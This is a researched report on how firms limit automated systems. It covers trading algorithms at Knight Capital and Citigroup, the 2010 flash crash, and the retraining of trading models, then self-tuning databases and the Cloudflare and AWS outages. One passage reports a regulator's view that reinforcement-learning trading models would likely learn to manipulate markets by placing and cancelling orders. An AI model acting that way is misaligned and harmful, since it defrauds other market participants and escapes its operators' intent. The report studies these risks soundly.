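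A trading firm can limit what an algorithm does in the market, for example by capping the size of its orders, or how it learns, for example by requiring a test before a retrained model goes live. Most limits in trading restrict what the algorithm does. They apply equally to a program that follows fixed rules, which isn't an automated optimization loop, and to one that refits its model on recent data. If a refit goes wrong, these limits may be the firm's only protection.

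### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it about $440 million in 45 minutes, a figure later raised to more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated and published its findings as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

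Knight's order router took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. An old function in the router, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, used a counter to stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest the old function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on/off flag, but a technician didn't copy it to one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated the old function on that server, and without the counter it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

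From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed the growing position at the opening and couldn't find its source. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Going back to an earlier version is usually a good response to a bad update, but here the earlier version contained the fault, so removing the new code activated the old function on those servers too.

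The router did not learn from its results, so the case is evidence only about limits on actions. Knight had several such limits, but most had a gap that mattered in this case.

| Limit | What Knight had | What a working version might have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order rate | No adequate check on the router's output | Slowed the build-up and given staff time |
| Position | A $2 million limit on the account that received the shares, with no automatic stop | Stopped the orders almost at once |
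| Loss | Automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group | Stopped the orders at a chosen loss |
| Kill switch | No procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved | Ended the episode once somebody used it |
| Price | A cap of 9.5% from the market price, which didn't cover orders received before the opening | Little, because it allows wrong orders at normal prices |

The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) lists the first four as controls that might have contained the loss. A cap on the size of each order would probably not have helped, since the average trade was about 100 shares.

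Knight would have lost much less if its $2 million position limit had stopped trading automatically. If the unwanted position had grown at an even pace, it would have passed the limit in under a second. An automatic stop at $2 million might have interrupted normal business, because the account also held positions left over from ordinary trading. But at the same pace, a stop at $100 million would have acted after about 40 seconds, with a loss of very roughly $7 million. The SEC suggests comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it, which would have worked without a dollar limit.

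A kill switch would have depended more on people, because someone would have had to recognise the problem from incomplete figures and be willing to stop a large part of the firm's business. Knight's monitoring screen didn't display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

### What the law already required

The SEC made some of these limits mandatory. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. These brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit and capital thresholds. The rule took effect in July 2011, with a later deadline for some parts, and it requires the chief executive to certify the controls each year. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate for 2012 that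 the SEC found defective.

Knight had therefore been breaking the rule for about a year when the fault occurred. The SEC (2013) describes an internal review that mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Knight's staff had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule, less than 3% of what the fault had cost it. The risk of such a loss should have been a much stronger reason than the risk of a fine to install an automatic stop, but Knight still had not installed one.

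### Two surveys of the same industry

For the study that appeared after Knight's loss, Chicago Fed researchers interviewed more than 30 trading firms, brokers, exchanges and technology suppliers. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems said that, to save time, they ran fewer checks on some strategies than on others. A few created new strategies by altering old code and released them within minutes. Two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm, as had every exchange. One firm had experienced two, the second caused by a bug introduced while fixing the first.

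A year later the Futures Industry Association, a trade group, published a much more reassuring survey. *Futures Industry Responds To CFTC Concept Release* (Flanagan, 2013) reports that every responding trading firm used some form of maximum order size, a check that incoming data were reasonable, and a throttle on repeated automatic trades. Every responding futures broker had a kill switch or another way to stop orders.

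Both sets of answers can be true, because the questions were different. A firm that checks order sizes on nine of its ten strategies, but skips the check on the tenth to save time, uses "some form of" the control and also runs fewer checks for speed. Knight could have truthfully reported having position limits, price limits and an automatic loss shutdown on the morning of its accident. The surveys were a year apart, so some firms may also have added checks in response to Knight's accident.

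The Chicago Fed's interviews are better evidence than the industry survey about whether firms fully applied the limits. The researchers asked about differences between strategies and about failures, and firms had little reason to invent embarrassing answers. The sample was small, though, and the published summary doesn't give the number of firms behind "two-thirds". The industry survey was part of a response to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, which was considering new rules. The association's members had an interest in showing that they already controlled their risks. The trading firm Citadel told the CFTC that there was no assurance every firm would have effective controls, and it wanted exchanges to have kill switches as a backstop.

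Firms at every stage of trading told the Chicago Fed that they looked to regulators to set best practices and to monitor compliance. That makes sense if each firm feared losing trades to rivals with fewer checks. A check at the exchange avoids this problem because it delays everyone who trades there equally.

### When a firm's own pause hurts the market

A limit can also work as the firm intended and still do damage. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The main official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

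That afternoon, a fund manager started an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. To limit its rate of selling, the algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms that buy and resell within seconds or less, bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

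The limit had become part of a feedback loop like the one in the retraining example. Suppose that each contract the algorithm sells leads to m contracts of trading in the following minute, on top of b contracts that would have changed hands anyway. If the algorithm sells s contracts in one minute, in the next it sells

s′ = 0.09 × (b + m × s)

The feedback strength e is 0.09m, so sales grow without limit when m is greater than about 11. Nobody knows what m was that afternoon, and it certainly changed from minute to minute. But the equation shows that a cap on an algorithm's share of trading is a weak limit if its own orders can increase total trading. A fixed limit on contracts per minute, or a minimum price, would not have had this fault.

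The futures exchange's systems then stopped trading for five seconds, and the price of the futures began to recover, but trading in individual shares remained disrupted. Many firms' systems had paused automatically because prices had moved past preset thresholds. Pausing made sense for each firm, because a sudden fall might have meant that its data were wrong, or that an exchange would later cancel its trades and leave it with half of a two-part position. But so many buyers had gone that some sell orders could be filled only by placeholder bids of a cent or less. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values shortly before, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

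The self-protective pauses may well have left the market with few buyers, but it is hard to measure how much they contributed. After the automatic pauses, some traders returned with a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, some traded less, and others withdrew completely. The five-second halt at the futures exchange, by contrast, stopped sellers too and gave everyone time to return. US regulators soon introduced similar pauses for individual shares. A kill switch that is safe for one firm can therefore be dangerous when many firms use it at once, and a test inside a single firm would not reveal the problem.

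### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He entered the figure in the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority describe the episode in their final notices to Citigroup Global Markets Limited (2024).

Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket. The remaining $189 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, went to an algorithm set to sell it over the rest of the day. A pop-up window had displayed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling. He cancelled the order after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Swedish shares briefly fell by about 8%, and other European markets also dropped. The two regulators fined the firm a total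 of about £62 million.

The algorithm followed its instructions, so the failure, as at Knight, was in the limits around it. Citigroup's systems had detected the error hundreds of times, but no control rejected the basket as a whole, and the trader who made the mistake was allowed to override the warnings.

European regulators responded by reviewing firms' controls across the EU in 2024. Most firms had built such controls into their trading, but the regulators found that practices differed and were not always robust. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) therefore distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. A soft block is a warning that the trader may dismiss. A hard block stops the order, and traders may not override it, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit.

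ESMA also wants firms to apply size limits both to the original order and to the pieces an algorithm splits it into. Every piece of Citigroup's order could have been a normal size even though the total was absurd. The briefing isn't binding, but EU law already requires hard blocks. Under the RTS 6 rules, which took effect in 2018, firms must limit the price, value and volume of their orders, the number of messages they send, and repeated executions by the same strategy.

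The UK FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) suggests that basic controls are now widespread. All ten firms it covered, which trade with their own money, had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. At many of them, an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm's own server. Some firms had weak testing, poor records or compliance staff who didn't understand the controls well. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two firms, according to its reply to an information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

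The review covered only ten firms, and examining documents and interviewing staff can't show how a control performs in a crisis. Still, the contrast with Chicago in 2012 is considerable. By 2025 the British firms had worked under detailed rules for more than seven years, with supervisors who could ask for evidence. The review can't separate the effect of the law from that of the losses at Knight and Citigroup, but voluntary restraint alone seems unlikely to explain the contrast.

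### Why nobody slowed down alone

Firms accepted caps on orders and losses, but they kept spending heavily on speed. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) explain why in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. They studied two investments that track the S&P 500 index, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When the price of one moves, the other should follow almost immediately, and whoever trades first before it does makes a nearly certain profit.

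In 2005 the typical price gap lasted 97 milliseconds, and by 2011 it lasted 7. The profit from a typical gap hardly changed even though firms had become much faster, so they had to keep buying speed to have a chance of earning it. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

Ordinary investors pay for part of this race. When news arrives, a trading firm that has offered to buy or sell at a posted price has to withdraw the offer before rivals can trade against the outdated price. If N equally fast firms react and only one is trying to withdraw its offer, that firm loses with probability (N − 1)/N, or five times out of six when there are six firms. To cover these losses, it widens the gap between its buying and selling prices, so everyone who trades with it pays more.

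Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured the races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. They obtained the London Stock Exchange's records of all messages over about two months in 2015, including failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data leave out. Firms raced to trade each large company's shares about once a minute. The typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms won more than 80% of them. The average prize was only about £2, but races accounted for roughly a fifth of trading in those shares. The researchers estimate that removing the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, and that races across the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year.

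These timings also explain what firms told the Chicago Fed. A check that takes 10 millionths of a second makes no difference to a firm that holds shares for a day, but it can make a firm that competes on speed lose a typical race. The fastest strategies therefore gain the most from skipping checks, and they can also do the most damage before a person reacts.

An example shows why firms treat speed differently from losses. Suppose five firms share race profits of $100 million a year, and staying fast costs each firm $15 million.

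| What the firms do | A fast firm earns | A slow firm earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five stay slow | – | $20 million |
| All five pay for speed | $5 million | – |
| One pays, four stay slow | $85 million | $0 |
| Four pay, one stays slow | $10 million | $0 |

All five firms would be better off if none of them paid for speed. But each earns more by paying, whatever the others do, so none has an incentive to slow down alone. A loss limit is different because most of its benefit goes to the firm that adopts it. Knight's owners would have gained from a working position limit even if no other firm had one. Firms will thus tend to adopt limits that mainly protect themselves and neglect those that mostly benefit rivals and customers.

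### Speed bumps

An exchange can slow everyone who trades on it, which removes the disadvantage of slowing down alone. IEX, a US stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second by sending them through 38 miles of coiled fibre. An equal delay doesn't by itself change who arrives first, but IEX doesn't delay its own automatic updates to certain orders whose prices follow the wider market. Those prices are therefore updated before a fast trader's order can get through the coil and trade at the outdated price.

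Budish and his co-authors proposed a stronger limit, in which an exchange collects orders for a short period and then trades them all at one price. If one firm is 0.1 milliseconds faster than another and the exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, the difference matters only when news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds, which happens about one time in a thousand. Otherwise both firms submit their orders in time, and the one offering the better price gets the trade.

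Exchanges also compete for business, which can make a speed bump hard to sustain. NYSE American, a small exchange owned by the New York Stock Exchange's parent company, introduced a 350-microsecond delay in 2017 and removed it in 2019 after failing to attract much trading. IEX has kept its delay since it opened, but handles only a few per cent of US share trading. No major US stock exchange has replaced continuous trading with frequent auctions. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) suggest in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that this is because exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, and would lose some of it if speed mattered less.

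A speed bump can also favour one group of traders over another. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began to delay orders that would trade immediately, but not certain orders that posted new prices. This gave firms with posted prices extra time to withdraw them. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that the change raised trading costs in the wider market. Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, studied the same change and found no evidence of such an effect. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the delay. Regulators can also block such delays, as the SEC did in 2020 when it rejected a similar one-sided delay at the US exchange Cboe EDGA.

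### Do firms limit how their algorithms learn?

*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), by the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), reports that the competitive advantage is shifting from speed toward better models and more computing power. If so, the pressure that led firms to skip checks on their fastest strategies could now lead them to test retrained models less thoroughly.

The best available evidence on these models is a 2022 investigation by the same regulator, the AFM, which surveyed and interviewed several Dutch high-frequency firms. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* reports that 80–100% of these firms' algorithms for shares and futures included machine learning. Most of the models used hundreds or thousands of measurements, mainly of the orders waiting at the exchange, to predict the price of a share or futures contract a moment ahead. The firms regularly updated the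 weights, which determine how much each measurement counts, and the AFM notes that each update could change how an algorithm behaves.

The firms limited how their algorithms could act on a prediction. Programmers had written fixed rules for sending, changing and cancelling orders, and the model supplied only the prediction that those rules used. Such an algorithm can't develop a new trading tactic, however often the firm retrains it, but it can still do harm within the rules. If a faulty update makes every prediction 1% too high, the algorithm will buy at prices that are too high until it reaches its position limit.

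None of the firms used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error which action earns the most. The AFM thought it likely that such a model would learn to manipulate the market, for instance by placing and then cancelling orders to move the price. The firms also considered this risk substantial if RL was applied naively. But the study reports no firm that had ruled RL out, and most thought it might become promising, so the study doesn't support reading its absence as restraint. The firms also needed fixed rules for trading because the kind of machine learning they used produces predictions, not actions. Those rules limited what the algorithm could do, whether or not anyone had chosen them for safety.

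Most of the firms weren't very worried that their models were hard to explain. They argued that an algorithm should be judged on its orders and trades, however it arrives at them. This is a reasonable case for limiting an algorithm's actions, since an oversized order is dangerous whatever produced it. But a firm that looks only at orders may not discover a bad update until the model is trading with real money. It may also miss a gradual change in which each order looks normal on its own.

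Later evidence suggests that the use of learning has grown. *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) reports the AFM's survey of 323 Dutch financial firms in the first half of 2025, including 36 that trade with their own money. Of these 36, 26 used AI or planned to within a year, and 65% of the 26 used it to tune the settings of trading algorithms. That is close to an automated optimization loop, although the survey doesn't show whether a person approved the new settings. Thirteen firms across the whole survey reported using RL, but they might not be trading firms or might use it for something other than trading. Their answers therefore don't contradict the 2022 finding, though that finding may no longer hold.

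Fully autonomous trading remains uncommon. The AFM's 2026 study of capital markets found that trading by AI agents was not widespread and that people still usually designed the approvals around it. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the wholesale markets standards body FMSB, calls the use of more advanced AI in financial markets "relatively nascent", though simpler statistical learning has long been used there.

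### When is a retrained algorithm a new one?

EU rules require a firm to retest an algorithm after a material change. In its report on the 2022 investigation, the AFM asked whether retraining counts as a material change. A firm that refits its model every night would have to test it every night if all retraining counted, but if none did, retraining could change the model completely without a test.

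The FCA's 2025 review found that most of the ten firms had a written definition of a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, and some checked for material changes that staff had misclassified as minor. Firms released algorithms gradually, often starting with small pilot trades. They kept these controls in a competitive business. But the review doesn't report how firms classified routine retraining. A gradual release would be difficult to repeat every night, so frequent updates probably go through a lighter process.

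In its 2026 briefing, ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider testing again, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests whenever an update changes the average order size by more than 5%, and each weekly update raises it by 1%. No update triggers a test, yet after a year the average order is 68% larger. If the firm instead compares each new version with the last one it tested, the fifth update triggers a test. This rule takes almost no extra effort to run, but the firm has to keep the tested version and decide which measures of behaviour matter.

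The AFM's 2026 study warns that when models learn from their own trading, later training can weaken safeguards that worked at first. It recommends that firms be able to show that the limits still work after retraining. It suggests that they keep, at minimum, records of the model's versions, its retraining history, any changes to its objective, and a log of interventions. A firm has an easier task if its limit is outside the model, such as a position limit on a separate server, because retraining can't change it.

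These are mostly expectations about how firms should follow existing rules, and there is little published evidence that firms meet them. In the AFM's *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), the regulator announced that it would ask a number of firms and banks for their annual validation reports in the third quarter of 2026. It would pay particular attention to machine learning and to how firms define a material change. Those reports could show how often firms test a retrained model before it trades.

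## How do operators limit self-tuning databases, cloud systems and automated machine learning?

Self-tuning databases have a better public record than trading models. Microsoft runs a self-tuning service on several million databases, and its researchers have published how often the changes fail, while regulators are still asking trading firms how often they test a retrained model. Failures also do less harm in a database than on an exchange or in a rocket. A bad index slows some queries until the service deletes it, so Microsoft can try changes on live databases.

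### How Microsoft's automatic indexing checks itself

An index lets a database find one customer's orders without reading every row, but it takes up space, and the database has to update it whenever the data change. The best set of indexes therefore depends on which queries people run, and it changes when they start running different ones.

*Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft's cloud database service adds and removes indexes automatically. The tuner uses the query optimizer, the part of the database that determines how to run each query, to estimate the resources a query would need if a certain index existed. It builds promising indexes when database activity is low, then compares performance before and after. If performance got worse or didn't clearly improve, it removes the index. According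 to Microsoft's documentation, the comparison takes between 30 minutes and 72 hours, and a slowdown at any point during that period triggers immediate removal.

The range is wide because some queries run far more often than others. By a standard rule of thumb, a fair test needs about 16 × (σ/δ)² runs before the change and as many after it, where σ is the normal variation in running time and δ is the smallest change worth detecting. If σ is 50% of the average and δ is 10%, the test needs about 400 runs on each side of the change. A query that runs every second reaches 400 in under seven minutes, while one that runs every ten minutes takes almost three days. A month-end report may not run at all in 72 hours, so an index could slow it down badly and still pass.

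The new index is already in use while this test runs, so the test isn't strictly a release gate. The test runs on customers' own queries, and a bad index can slow their database. That seems acceptable, since the service can remove the index completely. It would be a poor way to test Knight Capital's order router, because removing faulty code doesn't reverse the trades it has made.

Microsoft also limits what the tuner can do. The tuner doesn't recommend indexes that would fill the database beyond 90% of its maximum size, or indexes for tables larger than 10 gigabytes. It drops an index only if it is a duplicate or no query has used it for 90 days, and it never drops one that enforces a rule such as "no two orders share a number". These limits have gaps too. The tuner could drop an index that is used only for the annual accounts, because 90 days could pass without a query using it. And once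 the tuner starts building an index in a quiet period, it continues even if the load suddenly rises.

### How often the changes fail

The service had to remove about 11% of the indexes it created because they made queries much slower. Wu, Dutt and colleagues (2025) still quote this figure from the 2019 paper in *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning*, although they work at Microsoft themselves.

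Their own tests show why an average gain isn't enough. They tuned 724 queries one at a time, from four public benchmarks and ten real databases. Total running time fell by 47%, from 5.44 hours to 2.88, but 46 queries (6.35%) became significantly slower. They also had the tuner add one index at a time, as a live service might. On one of the real databases, only 20 of 140 such steps slowed a query significantly, yet total running time rose by more than half, from 8.73 hours to 13.32. (The 11% counts indexes and the 6.35% counts queries, so the lower number doesn't mean that the tuner has improved.)

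Most of the serious slowdowns happened because the optimizer underestimated how many rows a query would touch, so a slow method that used the new index looked fast. Suppose reading a whole table takes 5 seconds and looking up one row through an index takes 0.1 milliseconds. If the optimizer estimates 100 lookups, the index appears to cut the time to a hundredth of a second. If the query really needs a million lookups, it takes 100 seconds. The tuner relies on the same optimizer for its recommendations, so it makes the same mistake. Like the designer in Rohrs's example, it relies on an incomplete model, and only a measurement on the real system can correct the error.

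Wu and colleagues propose checking for this pattern before building the index, using row counts the database has already recorded. Their detector would work as a release gate and spare customers part of the trial. It can't replace the trial, because Wu and colleagues don't rule out new kinds of slowdown in new databases. Meta's index manager also relies less on the optimizer. Yadav, Valluri and Zaït report in *AIM* (2026) that Meta has validated it on thousands of databases behind its products, with what they call a "no regression" guarantee.

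Customers can have Microsoft's service only recommend tuning changes, or let it apply them without approval. Das and colleagues report that the service applied them automatically for a large fraction of databases. This is limited evidence of customers' trust, because in 2018 Microsoft had begun switching automatic tuning on for customers who hadn't chosen a setting.

Customers who create a recommended index by hand may get less protection. According to *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018), the service doesn't test the result if someone copies a recommendation and runs it as an ordinary database command. If they click "Apply" in Microsoft's web portal instead, the service tests the index and removes it if it is bad. Approving an index without measuring its effect probably doesn't add much safety, because the common fault is an error in the optimizer's estimate, which is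 hard to spot by reading the recommendation.

### Google's Autopilot

Google's Autopilot sets how much computing power and memory a program may use and how many copies of it run. Engineers used to set these values themselves. A program may crash if it exceeds its memory limit, and it slows down when it reaches its processor limit. Engineers therefore requested more than their programs needed, and Google had to keep idle machines.

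Google's Autopilot records what each program uses and calculates a new allowance from a moving window of recent data or with a machine-learning model. A separate component passes the allowance to Google's cluster manager. Programs under Autopilot left 23% of their allowance unused, compared with 46% for manually managed programs (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, *Autopilot*, 2020). At those rates, a program that needs 54 gigabytes of memory would reserve about 70 under Autopilot and 100 under manual management. Severe problems from running out of memory were also one-tenth as common under Autopilot.

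The main danger is cutting capacity too far. A program that has reached its processor allowance can't use any more, so its recorded usage will equal the allowance however much more it needed. A poorly designed tuning loop could then treat the allowance as correct. Removing capacity too quickly can bring a service down, while adding it too quickly wastes money, so Autopilot limits how quickly it removes capacity. It can wait before removing copies of a program, remove them gradually, and ignore small changes. The Norwegian supermarket's limit on price increases also applies in only one direction.

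Teams that distrust Autopilot's standard calculation can supply their own. By 2020, programs under Autopilot accounted for over 48% of the computing resources in use at Google. Reaching that share took considerable effort. Google showed reluctant teams what Autopilot would have recommended for their programs, and it moved some categories of programs to Autopilot automatically. The 48% therefore reflects Google's policy as well as engineers' confidence.

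### Why people stay involved in AutoML

Automated machine learning (AutoML) applies the same idea to building models. The software tries many model types and settings and keeps the combination that predicts best on test data. Some products also prepare the data and deploy the finished model.

*Whither AutoML?* (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 16 people who had used automated machine learning tools at work, including a product manager at a large retailer and a director of data science at a travel company. It concludes that people are indispensable and complete automation is infeasible. Users brought knowledge of their field that the software lacked and compensated for its blind spots, and working on the model by hand made them trust it more. Some also had to persuade colleagues to adopt the resulting model, which is hard when nobody can explain it.

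This limit is only partly deliberate. The open-source tools of the time generally offered little help with evaluating, deploying and monitoring a model, so somebody had to do that work whether or not the company wanted a person there. Some cloud products could take a model all the way into service, but Google's didn't let users choose the type of model or see its inner workings. A person who approves a model under those conditions can check little besides its test score. Xin and colleagues mention earlier experiments that questioned the value of human judges who come in at the end, because the judges anchored on the machine's recommendation. They reply that their own interviewees influenced the work at many earlier points.

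The interviews took place between October 2019 and March 2020, and nine of the participants were personal contacts of the researchers. The judgment "infeasible" was based on the tools of that period, and AI agents can now do much of the programming involved. The finding about colleagues may hold for longer, since a company will still want somebody to be responsible for a model.

Sixteen interviews also can't show how often companies let retrained models go live without approval, and nobody seems to have measured this. The best recent evidence comes from individual failures, such as that of Cloudflare's bot detector.

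### Cloudflare's bot detector, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and filters out attacks. One of its machine-learning models scores every request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model reads a file of *features*, the traits it uses to make its prediction. Cloudflare's systems regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network without human approval. Cloudflare wanted fast updates because attackers change tactics quickly.

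On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the access permissions on a database, which caused the query that produced a machine learning model's feature file to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software reserved memory for at most 200 (Cloudflare, 2025). The faulty file exceeded that limit, so the software crashed and visitors to Cloudflare's customers' websites saw error pages.

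The cap of 200 caught the bad file, but the programmers hadn't given the software a safe fallback, such as continuing to use the previous file. As a result, an otherwise harmless duplication caused a worldwide failure.

The speed of the updates also made the fault harder to find. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so the system could produce either a good file or a bad one every five minutes, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers suspected an attack. The failures began at 11:20 UTC, but engineers did not stop the automatic updates until 14:24. They then replaced the bad file with an older one, which restored most traffic by 14:30. Stopping the updates alone would have left the bad file in place.

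Cloudflare already released new software versions in stages, first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, and a bad result at any stage automatically reversed the release. It had built these checks for programs, and the configuration data that controlled those programs, including the feature file, had never gone through them. Cloudflare's recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), says the company had to treat configuration changes with the same caution.

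### Cloudflare's repairs

On 5 December 2025, before Cloudflare had fixed this, it failed again when an urgent change to its security tools disrupted 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers had used a kill switch to disable an internal testing tool, and this untried combination exposed an old bug. Cloudflare had promised more kill switches two weeks earlier. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) comments that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can bring new ways to fail.

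After the second outage, the operator said it would lock down all changes to its network until it had better ways to reverse them. The recovery plan from two weeks later describes software releases several times a day. The lockdown was therefore brief or partial, unless the plan was describing only normal operations.

In the plan, Cloudflare promised staged releases for configuration on all production systems by the end of March 2026. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, reports that the work is complete. A new feature file now reaches a small share of traffic first, and the system rolls it back if problems appear. If the software can't read a new file, it keeps the old one, and if there is no old one, it lets traffic through without a score. More than 200 staff practised emergency access in a drill on 7 April. Cloudflare seems to have finished only a few weeks late, although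 the wording has changed from all production systems to "most cases".

A staged release could greatly reduce the damage from a failure like the one in November, which affected most traffic for about 190 minutes. If the first stage covers 1% of traffic and monitoring takes five minutes to detect a crash, the damage is equivalent to three seconds of a full outage. This calculation assumes that the fault is as obvious as a crash. For customers on Cloudflare's older software that day, sites stayed up but every request got a bot score of zero, so those who blocked likely bots turned away real visitors. A check that counts error pages would not have detected this problem.

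Another outage came from the repair programme. On 20 February 2026, a new automated task removed internet addresses that customers were still using. Staff had previously done such removals by hand, and Cloudflare (2026) explains that it automated them as part of its effort to make changes safer. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) calls clean-up "an inherently dangerous process". Even a slow, error-prone manual step can catch a mistake that its automated replacement misses.

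### Amazon's DNS automation, October 2025

A clean-up task also caused the larger Amazon outage of October 2025. The automation at fault followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, so the case is evidence about limits on automatic changes in general.

DNS, the domain name system, is the internet's address book. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, uses it to direct requests for its database DynamoDB to machines with spare capacity. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a program called the Planner, which monitored the machines' health and regularly wrote a new plan of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans. Each Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but only once, before applying it.

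On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events is AWS's.

| What happened | Plan in force |
| --- | --- |
| Enactor A checked that plan 100 was newer than plan 99, then got stuck | 99 |
| The Planner went on writing plans, and Enactor B applied plan 120 | 120 |
| Enactor A got going again and applied plan 100, relying on its old check | 100 |
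| Enactor B's clean-up deleted plans much older than 120, including plan 100 | None |

DynamoDB's main address in the region no longer pointed to any servers, and the deletion left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers needed 50 minutes to find the cause and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Other services that depended on the database took until the following afternoon to recover. The check was sensible, but it needed to run when the Enactor wrote the plan, and the clean-up needed a rule against deleting anything in use.

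A second automatic system then made the recovery harder. AWS's load balancers spread traffic over several machines and drop those that fail a health check. New machines joined before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines alternately failed and passed the check. This overloaded the checking system, and the delays caused it to take whole data-centre zones out of service. If three zones each run at 60% of capacity, losing one raises the load on the other two to 90%, and losing two raises the load on the last to 180%.

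AWS promised a cap on how much capacity a load balancer may remove in this way. But when two zones really are broken, the cap will make the load balancer keep sending traffic to one of them.

The two companies stopped three automatic systems in these outages, and brought them back in quite different ways.

| System | Stopped | Restored | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS's DNS Planner and Enactor | Worldwide, after the outage | No date in AWS's report | Fix and extra checks, promised before any restart |
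| AWS's automatic removal of zones | 9:36 am, 20 October | 2:09 pm the same day | Cap on removals, still in development at the restart |
| Cloudflare's feature-file updates | 14:24 UTC, 18 November | No time in Cloudflare's report | Staged release and fallback, complete by May 2026 |

Neither company mentions a regulator's order in its report, so these limits look voluntary, though made under heavy pressure from customers. The DNS freeze is the most demanding of the three. AWS calls this automation crucial for adding capacity and handling broken hardware, yet disabled it worldwide because of a fault in one region. It is unclear whether the freeze lasted until the repairs were ready. In July 2026, AWS's list of reports on major incidents had no entry newer than this outage, which is equally consistent with a safe restart and with no restart.

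AWS restored the automatic removal of zones before the new cap existed. This was a reasonable risk, because the missing network settings that had caused the health checks to give wrong results were now in place, and without automatic removal a zone that was really broken would have stayed in service. Until the cap was added, however, faulty health checks could still have caused the system to remove too many healthy zones.

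### Do gates loosen as trust grows?

Microsoft first expanded the automatic tuning it turns on by default, then cut it back. Automatic tuning became generally available in early 2016 as an option. From January 2018, Microsoft gradually switched it on for everyone who hadn't set a preference, saying that it had proved its value and didn't disturb customers' work. Microsoft's *New Azure SQL Database automatic tuning default settings* (2020) announced that automatic index creation and removal would be off by default from March 2020. A milder function, which returns a query to its last good method when a new one is slower, stayed on. Microsoft said only that the new defaults would provide optimal performance. Complaints, costs or the 11% failure rate might explain the change.

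The newer SQL database in Fabric, Microsoft's data platform, creates indexes automatically by default. The blog SQL Troubles (2025) describes an attempt in January 2025, before the database's general release, to switch off another part of its automatic tuning. The attempt failed with an error saying that the platform didn't support the command. Microsoft has since given customers some more control. *What’s new and improved for SQL database in Fabric (Generally Available)* (idrismotiwala, 2026) announces a cap on the computing power a database may use, under the slogan "Autonomous by default, configurable by design". Unlike automatic index creation, a new self-tuning function that compacts indexes is off by default during its trial period.

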